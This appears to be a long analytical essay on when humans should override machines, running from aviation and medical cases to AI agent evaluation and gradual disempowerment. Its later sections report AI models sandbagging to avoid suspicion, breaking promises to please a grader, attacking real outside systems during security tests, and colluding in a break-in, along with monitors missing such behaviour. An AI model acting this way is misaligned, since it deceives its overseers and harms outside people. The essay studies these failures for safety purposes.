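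This is the best evidence that an overseer can add something to a stronger machine. But GPT-4o is far behind today's models. The participants also had time to talk, which a doctor planning treatment might have but a driver with two seconds to react would not.

Medical trials often don't compare doctors using AI with the AI alone, which is the comparison that matters here. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. That is a good reason to give doctors the AI, but without the AI's own score, we can't tell whether the doctors improved on it. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* did test the AI alone. Physicians with a language model scored a median of 76%, against 74% for those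 without it, and the model alone did much better than either group. The JAMA essay proposed removing the doctor because of gaps like this.

### Why good advice did not help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail what goes wrong. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely a disease was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged their answers against the combined opinion of five experts, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

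The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though their answers moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The estimates helped when they were confident that a disease was absent and did harm when they were uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the diagnoses, so the radiologists had something to contribute.

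Agarwal and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its estimate as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray, so they in effect counted the same evidence twice.

Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow is four times as common in those who have it. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the odds of disease at 4 to 1, or 80%. An AI that has picked up only the same shadow will also report 80%. Its report adds nothing, but a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the AI has picked up something else as well, the radiologist should take its report into account, but can't tell from the number alone whether it has.

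In the researchers' model, seeing the AI's advice can make a radiologist worse off if they double count information, but giving the advice too little weight only wastes some of it. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, has therefore suggested that a slightly weaker AI could be more helpful if it used information that the person did not have.

The researchers concluded that most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found a similar result with people checking whether statements were true. The best arrangement let the AI decide when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases. Participants underused the AI's advice mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, not because they distrusted the AI.

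Human override that adds errors when applied to every decision can reduce them when limited to the right cases. Consider again the machine that makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and suppose that half of them fall in 200 cases that depend on something the machine cannot know, such as a drug missing from the patient's records. If the same person, with the same c and f, reviews only those 200 cases, they correct 25 errors and spoil one or two correct decisions. About 77 errors remain, compared with 149 when the person reviews everything.

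That gain shrinks as the machine learns more of what people know. The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. The estimate covers untrained people judging written statements. A radiologist who has the patient's history, or a nurse who can see that the patient is turning blue, may have more to add.

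### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without air traffic control. When two such aircraft come too close, their computers coordinate to issue instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

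FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that at 21:34:49 (UTC) a controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system on each aircraft, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's co-pilot said "It says 'climb'", and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the instruction, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, and all 71 people on board died.

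TCAS had better information than the controller. It was tracking both aircraft and had coordinated their manoeuvres, while he did not know it had issued any instructions. He was working alone and moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had shut down his visual conflict warning and the main telephone line, so a controller in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not get through. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was coming from the left.

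The controller's instruction to the Tupolev to descend was not dangerous by itself. The collision happened at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Either the controller's plan or the collision-avoidance system's would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Overriding a machine is especially risky when another machine's instructions will only work if the first machine's are followed too.

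The Tupolev's crew had little way of knowing this. Their manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional one. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, lists the crew's descent against the TCAS advice among the immediate causes, but also attributes the accident to incomplete and partly contradictory rules. The problem had already appeared in Japan in January 2001, when a controller confused two flights and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed him instead of TCAS's instruction to climb, while a DC-10 descended on TCAS's advice. The crews could see each other and swerved in time to avoid a collision, though the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

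International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise, but many do not, or do so incorrectly. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* examined radar data from nine million flight hours in Europe and classed only 38% of TCAS instructions as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the instruction or flew the opposite way. Responses were much better after 12 seconds, but almost a third were still wrong. Some of these pilots probably reacted slowly rather than choosing to disobey, and FlightGlobal reports that the study could not directly determine whether safety had suffered. Most ignored warnings end without a collision, so pilots rarely learn that they were wrong to ignore one. To improve compliance, Airbus has introduced autopilot functions, which it describes in *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*.

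### A machine that overrides the pilot

In some fighter jets, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and takes control from the pilot to pull up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Pilots can black out in tight turns, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into a hillside. According to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, crashes of this kind cause 75% of deaths in F-16s, and the system can prevent 98% of them.

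The laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both organisations helped to develop the system and have an interest in its success, but these saves are easier to believe than most because it is clear, even without a control group, what would have happened otherwise. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and lived because the aircraft pulled up by itself.

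The condition for override applies here too, but the machine now corrects the pilot's errors, and f is the share of safe manoeuvres it interrupts. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, so a system that activated early would interrupt many safe manoeuvres, perhaps in combat. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, says the system should activate only when it must to prevent a collision. Waiting until then keeps f low and leaves few cases in which the pilot could have judged the situation better. Defence Blog notes that the pilot can also override the system.

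### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX also had software that could act against its pilots, but there it contributed to two crashes. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS kept pushing it down.

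Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the aircraft handle differently from older 737s. MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On the Ethiopian flight, one sensor read about 75 degrees and the other about 15, so a simple comparison would have shown that something was wrong.

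The Lion Air pilots could tell that the nose should not be going down. They did not know that an automated system, MCAS, was pushing it down, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the manuals. The captain raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time MCAS lowered it again. He then handed the controls to the co-pilot, who countered MCAS less strongly, and the aircraft crashed.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault the day before. That crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. They did not fully describe the problem in the aircraft's log, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

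By the time of the Ethiopian flight, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and the switches. The crew used them, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the stabiliser by hand. They switched the electric power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors, to act only once each time it detected a high angle, and never to push harder than pilots could counter with the control column.

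### Who knew better, and who knew it

| Case | Who had the better information | What the crew knew | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | The machine | Their manual ranked the controller above it | They overrode it, and 71 people died |
| Unconscious F-16 pilot | The machine | Nothing | It took over, and the pilot lived |
| Lion Air, October 28 | The crew | Enough to switch off the motor | They landed safely |
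| Lion Air, October 29 | The crew | That the nose should not drop, but not why it did | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines | The crew | What was wrong and how to switch it off | They could not move the stabiliser, and 157 people died |

A rule of always following the machine would have saved everyone at Überlingen but nobody on the 737 MAX, and a rule of always trusting the pilot would not have saved the F-16 trainee. The side with better information should have the final say, but the people involved may not be able to tell in the moment which side that is. The radiologists could not tell even with minutes to decide, and the Tupolev's crew had only 36 seconds. It is therefore better to decide in advance who has the final say for each machine and each kind of danger, as the rules for TCAS now do.

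A machine with final authority should also be able to detect when its own data is bad. TCAS computers in two aircraft exchange data and coordinate their instructions. MCAS acted on one sensor even though the aircraft carried a second sensor that contradicted it. When the two sensors disagree, there is no good reason to let the software overrule the pilots.

People who are given the final say need both the physical means to override the machine, which the Ethiopian crew lacked, and the freedom to do so. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who recognizes that a thyroid cyst is harmless, though an AI has marked it as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's verdict may lead to a needless biopsy, but to override it the doctor must write a justification, reassure the patient and face liability if the AI turns out to be right. These burdens may lead even a doctor who knows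 the AI is wrong to accept its verdict, and a hospital that punishes only mistaken overrides will get fewer correct ones too.

Accident reports cannot show whether helpful or harmful overrides are more common. The safe Lion Air flight of October 28 became famous only because the same aircraft crashed the next day. Pilots and doctors probably often correct machines without anyone recording it, and people probably often override a machine wrongly without causing harm. An airline or hospital can estimate both rates with catch trials if it mixes correct decisions in with the planted faults. A test that contains only faults doesn't measure how often an overseer rejects correct decisions, so an overseer who rejected everything would pass it.

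## Whether a good record can be trusted in AI agents

A safety record is a guide to the future only if the machine behaves in use as it did when people measured it and its new tasks resemble the old ones. Its behaviour must also not depend on who is scoring it or what they reward.

Waymo's driving software largely meets these conditions. The company counts crashes on ordinary trips, so its record covers the same driving it sells. Next month's streets will mostly look like last month's, though the record is a poor guide to freeway work zones. The software turns sensor readings into steering and braking, and presumably receives no information about regulators or crash statistics that could affect how it drives.

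A car can still fail the last condition if people design it to. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, so their good test results didn't show how much they polluted in normal use. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but training might make an AI agent behave similarly without anybody intending it.

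An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a long task by choosing its own steps, running commands and reading the results. The same agent might review software and order a hospital's drugs, and no set of tests can cover everything it might do. The text it reads may also include signs that somebody is testing it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that traditional hazard analysis works best for systems that behave predictably and do not learn or develop new abilities. AI may not meet these conditions.

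### Easy questions, asked again

Even a model with no stake in a test may fail a task very similar to one it has passed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups, each containing one question and three slight variations. Every model answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four versions in a group four times.

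| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in 16 tries | 100% |
| Right in all 16 tries | 80.5% to 92.4%, about 86% on average |

If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. But when one of the better models failed in a group, it usually failed on only one version and got the other three right every time, so success on a task does not guarantee success on a near copy of it.

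Different companies' models also tended to fail on the same version. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, though they rarely failed the other three. Using software from different makers, which could limit joint failures in driverless cars, would have given little protection in that case.

These results do not show that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had failed and that at least three out of four people could answer, so the selection favoured people. Yet people were right only 90.8% of the time on a single try. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 original questions, or 63%, whereas the five best models would be right on all four tries for 94% to 98% of all the questions. The comparison is rough because it is between four different people and one model answering four times.

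The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy, but almost always got logical deduction right, the task people did worst on. An overseer could therefore miss the models' errors. Someone who has just watched a machine solve a hard dosing problem, for example, is unlikely to check whether it has miscounted the vials on a tray.

### Pleasing the grader

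Companies train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can earn high scores either by doing what its developers intend or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two approaches give the same results as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

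This undermines the usual way of learning from a record, because a test is informative only where the two kinds behave differently. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be either kind, and both kinds would pass a given honesty test 99% of the time. The odds would still be even after 1,000 passes. If the grader-pleasing kind passed only 90% of the time, each pass would multiply the odds in favour of the other kind by 1.1 (99 divided by 90), and 50 passes would raise them to about 117 to 1.

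Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to make them behave differently. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. One of their experiments went like this:

1. They made two copies of the same version of the model.
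2. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. They trained the other on documents with these preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

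A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. A model that followed OpenAI's leaders would have broken it more often in the second case. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

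To check the method, the researchers also applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, such as users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

The 87% is not an estimate of how often released models break promises, because companies give those models safety training that these versions lacked, and o3 is an old model. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on only some of the tasks. But the training that produced this tendency was meant to improve the model's abilities, not to make it please its grader.

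More safety training may not remove the tendency either. If developers penalise dishonesty whenever they catch it, a model may learn to be honest, or it may learn only that this grader punishes dishonesty in this setting. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's own documentation in which a Claude model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

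### Tests that reached real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet connection, but a configuration error had given them one. Anthropic had first reported that the models seemed to believe everything they reached was part of a simulation. After a closer look, it regretted making such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

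The most serious incident involved the model Claude Mythos 5. To find out whether it could have recognised that its surroundings were real, the researchers showed separate copies of it each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1% of them as such in its written reasoning.

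The researchers also replayed parts of the incident with changes. In some replays, they added stronger signs that the systems were real just before the model committed to a harmful plan. The model then wrote that the systems might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Telling the model plainly that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using that route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

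Reminders quickly became less effective. A message telling the model to deal only with the systems named in its task stopped it in 90% of replays when the message came right before its next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the message. The original runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a rule an agent reads at the start of such a run may have little effect by the end.

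Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise. People had also made the incidents possible by telling the models to attack something, switching off the usual safeguards and leaving the connection open. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But its tests before release had not revealed misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intend) this severe, partly because none of them mixed signs that the setting was simulated with signs that it was real.

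The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident with the same model in July. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

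In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5 was the worst.

Good and bad results from such tests are both hard to interpret. A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because it has concluded that nothing around it is real. When Anthropic ran its newer models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, they acted in seriously harmful ways about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

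AI models also seem to be recognising tests more often. Anthropic's audits of the later Mythos 5.2 found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimated how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for this awareness.

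Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This seems right for safety-critical work, because a model that mistakes a real situation for a simulation can kill someone, and evaluators who excuse its behaviour in tests would miss that error.

### Low risk for the time being

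A company that cannot show that its models behave well can still argue that they are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. The company had previously rated it "very low", according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing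 from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing.

An AI agent's limited ability is a good reason to be confident that it won't cause a catastrophe, but only while the limit lasts, and agents become more powerful with each new version. This confidence also depends on someone measuring the limit. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do, although other evidence suggested that its abilities were roughly in line with the trend.

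Models can also cross a risk threshold before anyone is sure they have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with AI that does AI research. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

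A hospital also needs a much stronger assurance than a low risk of catastrophe. An agent that orders drugs does not have to be very capable to kill a patient, and METR's reviews did not cover that kind of harm.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people already accept AI results they may be unable to follow, without having to trust the AI. Kelly and colleagues note that the kind of models that get easy questions wrong have also contributed to formally verified work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A verified proof is protected from such mistakes because a separate program has checked every step.

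A recent example concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT, which is a list of conditions on a set of yes-or-no choices. Each condition specifies an answer for three of the choices and is met if at least one of those answers is chosen. The task is to find out whether any combination of choices meets all the conditions. With 100 choices there are about 10^30 combinations. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with the number of choices n, at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on this hypothesis.

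On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a refutation found by its AI, with a proof in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The process works as follows:

1. People write the claim in Lean, with an exact definition of every term.
2. The AI writes a proof in which each step follows from a basic rule or an earlier result.
3. A small checking program goes through the steps and rejects the whole proof if any of them fails.

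The checker accepts only valid steps, so it does not matter how the AI found the proof, how often it is wrong, or whether it was trying to please somebody. If 999 of its 1,000 attempts contain an error, the checker rejects those 999. People do have to trust the checker, but it is small enough for experts to examine, and they can use the same one for every proof. They also have to read the claim carefully to make sure it is the one they want proved.

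Understanding can still come later. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. They could look for these proofs knowing the result was true.

Few safety-critical tasks allow a check like this. The claim "this drug will help this patient" cannot be proved from definitions and rules of logic, because it depends on facts about the patient's body that nobody fully knows. To check an agent working on a hospital's computers, somebody would have to define "harm no one" precisely enough for a program to test every action against it. Run-time assurance has the same difficulty when no simple program can check the limits. In driving, most of what matters happens outside the software, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

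Proofs are more useful if the AI designs the machine instead of running it. An AI could write the program for an insulin pump, along with a proof that the program never orders more than a set dose in an hour. Engineers would check the proof and install the program. People would still have to test whether the blood-sugar sensor was accurate and whether the limit suited the patient, because the proof would not cover either. But they would no longer need to predict what an opaque system would do, because the AI would have no part in treating the patient.

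Some answers are easy to check without a formal proof. Anyone can test a proposed solution to 3-SAT by going through the conditions one at a time. Similarly, a hospital could let an opaque system draw up its operating schedule and use a simple program to confirm that no surgeon was due in two theatres at once. The schedule might still be poor in ways that nobody had written down.

### Looking inside the model

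Where no such check exists, people could try to find out what a model is responding to. When a neural network processes something, each of its units produces a number, called an activation. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that go with particular concepts, and they have found some that a model's written reasoning leaves out. Højmark and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic's models:

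- In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor reading the activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the instructions nor the model's text mentioned grading.
- In Claude Fable 5, the activations differed between training exercises that were easier and harder to cheat. When researchers weakened the pattern associated with the grader, the model behaved differently and earned lower scores.

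The second result is the stronger evidence. A pattern may merely accompany a decision, but if changing the pattern changes the behaviour, the pattern probably helped produce that behaviour.

The tools are much less able to explain a particular decision. In studying the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used one tool that describes activations in whole paragraphs but can give false descriptions, and another that scores how closely activations match words, but only single words. The researchers treated agreement between the two on a concept as meaningful evidence. Even then, they concluded only that the results "weakly suggested" that the model's statements might sometimes have been more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

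Anthropic's researchers still put more trust in a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because they have more experience interpreting them, but both have misled people. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% against 13%) when the researchers told it that its answer was a private note. An automatic monitor they tested, which reads a model's reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated.

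Interpretability can therefore provide warnings that tests of behaviour miss, but it cannot yet explain an agent's individual decisions or rule out dangerous reasons behind them. The monitor flagged unspoken thoughts about a grader in 5% of episodes, for example, but it may have missed others in the remaining 95%, and nobody can tell how many without already knowing which episodes contained them. Researchers can roughly estimate how much their tools miss by training models to have a known hidden aim and counting how often the tools find it, but planted aims may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

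## Whether a society can take control back

California could bar Waymo's cars from its freeways with little disruption because people could manage without them. A society that had handed over most of its driving, prescribing and power supply to machines might be unable to take back control, even if it had never decided to give up that option.

### How dependence builds up

Suppose that the hospitals in a region let an AI system manage their drugs:

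1. One hospital adopts the system, makes fewer errors and saves money.
2. The others follow, because patients and insurers ask why they still use the worse method.
3. Pharmacists have little left to do, so hospitals stop replacing those who retire, and universities close their courses.
4. Somebody finds a dangerous fault in the system, but switching it off would now harm more patients than leaving it on.

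Each decision, including the last, was reasonable at the time. Suppose the maker needs ten weeks to correct the fault, which will kill 50 patients in that time. If the hospitals switch the system off instead, pharmacists do what they can by hand, and 25 patients die for every 10% of the work left undone.

| Share of the work that people can still do by hand | Deaths if the hospitals switch the system off | Deaths if they leave it on |
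|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 |
| 90% | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 125 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the pharmacists' own errors, which would make switching off look worse. In this example, switching off stops being the safer choice once people can do less than 80% of the work, long before the last pharmacist retires. A worse fault would still justify it. If people can do only 50% of the work, the hospitals should still switch off a system that would otherwise kill 150 patients. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree. The less people can do by hand, the more harm a machine must be causing before it makes sense to stop it.

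### Joy's essay and its source

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an article in *Wired* magazine by Bill Joy, chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, brought this worry to a wide audience. It quotes a passage Joy had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which assumes that machines will one day do everything better than people. People would then let machines make more and more decisions because the results would be better. Humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it had to accept whatever they decided, even if people never deliberately surrendered power and the machines never seized it. Eventually nobody would be able to make the decisions that kept the system running, so turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

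When Joy turned the page, he learned that Kurzweil had taken the passage from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. He was right to separate the two, since a murderer's argument can still be sound. But the passage contains no evidence that the drift will happen. It describes a series of steps, and the drift would stop if any of them failed.

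### Why institutions might let it happen

Kaczynski's passage explains why people might be unable to switch the machines off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and companies might also stop trying to serve people. In its account, these institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they could not function without them. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did this work, people would lose that influence, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

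States that live on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. They depend less on taxing their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as examples of governments that can more easily ignore the public. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may fail to correct each other. If the state paid an income to everyone who lost a job to AI, for instance, it would replace their lost wages but make them depend on the state just as it was ceasing to need them. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

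### Testing the steps

When one organisation hands over control, competition pushes others to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose to those that don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes the related danger that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected what people value.

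Rules can limit how companies compete. Large airliners must carry at least two pilots, so no airline can undercut its rivals by flying with one. A similar rule could require every hospital to keep enough pharmacists. Kulveit and colleagues accept that such rules would help, but regard them as stopgaps. Costlier rules give companies more reason to evade them, and a country that imposes one alone may fall behind others. This objection applies more strongly to armies and AI laboratories, which compete across borders, than to hospitals, which mostly don't.

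A society could begin to lose its manual capacity before the machines are ready. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have less reason to learn a job, and employers less reason to train them, once both expect a machine to take it over. In 2016, for example, Geoffrey Hinton advised that people should stop training radiologists. If medical schools had followed his advice, hospitals would have been short of radiologists five years later and still without machines that could replace them.

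Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. They describe how each loss of influence causes further losses, but hardly any of the ways people might resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, Europe and China, because their laws and institutions differ.

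The history of resistance gives Jedlička's argument too little support, because the loom-breakers lost. The differences between countries are a better reason for hope. A country that adopts AI slowly will still have people who can do the work, and they could teach people in a faster-adopting country if it needed the skill again.

The most detailed criticism of the paper, a set of rough notes titled *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the companies and receive the profits after wages had disappeared. The leaders of the few dominant countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. The notes estimate that all humans losing power to well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or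 a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole will lose control, but it offers little comfort to anyone outside the small group that keeps control. Kaczynski's passage also allows for this outcome, in which a tiny elite controls the large systems and everyone else has no say. It may make little difference to a patient or a voter whether nobody can switch a system off or only its owners can.

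Another objection in the notes is that handing over decisions may not be bad if the AI is trustworthy, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Matthew Barnett makes a related point in a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, which is that few people now regret that aristocrats lost much of their relative power in the Industrial Revolution. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, who also needed food, courts and safe streets. Machines have no such needs, so the case for handing over decisions depends on whether they are trustworthy, and no available test can establish that for today's AI agents.

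*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a society can hand over a great deal of work without permanently losing control. People may keep the right to decide, the means to replace the machine, and institutions able to change the arrangement. In the hospital example, the region still has the right to decide but is losing the means to replace the system. It could recover them by training pharmacists, which would take years, or it could keep an older, simpler program in reserve, which wouldn't require giving the work back to people.

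### When nobody understands the whole

People already depend on systems that no one understands as a whole. Producing a cup of coffee takes farmers, shippers, roasters and many others, none of whom could do all the work. Nobody can follow everything that happens in a large power grid either. Yet such systems mostly work, and people can usually repair them when they fail. This is the best reason to doubt that a society must understand its machines to control them.

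On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio touched overgrown trees. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local control room, and the failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity. No one had foreseen that sequence, but specialists in power lines, software and control rooms each understood a part of it, and investigators combined their knowledge to work out what had happened. Two years later Congress made the industry's voluntary reliability standards mandatory.

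Divided expertise kept the grid governable because it met several conditions:

- Somebody understood each part well enough to find a fault in it.
- The specialists could explain their findings to investigators, who could check them.
- They did not all make the same mistakes.
- Operators could disconnect one part without shutting down the rest.

Replacing the specialists with AI would not affect the last condition, because a switch disconnects a power line whether a person or an AI advises the operator. The other conditions would become harder to meet. People may be unable to follow how an opaque system found a fault, though they can still check some of its findings directly, such as by inspecting the part it flagged.

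Independence is the condition most at risk. A thousand copies of an AI model have the same parameters, so they can all make the same errors. Human experts can share an error too, as surgeons did when they preferred radical mastectomy, but they train in different places and can change their minds one by one. Choosing models from different companies helps only partly, because Kelly and colleagues found that these models tend to fail on the same questions. AI agents may also cooperate when they are supposed to work separately, as OpenAI's did in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

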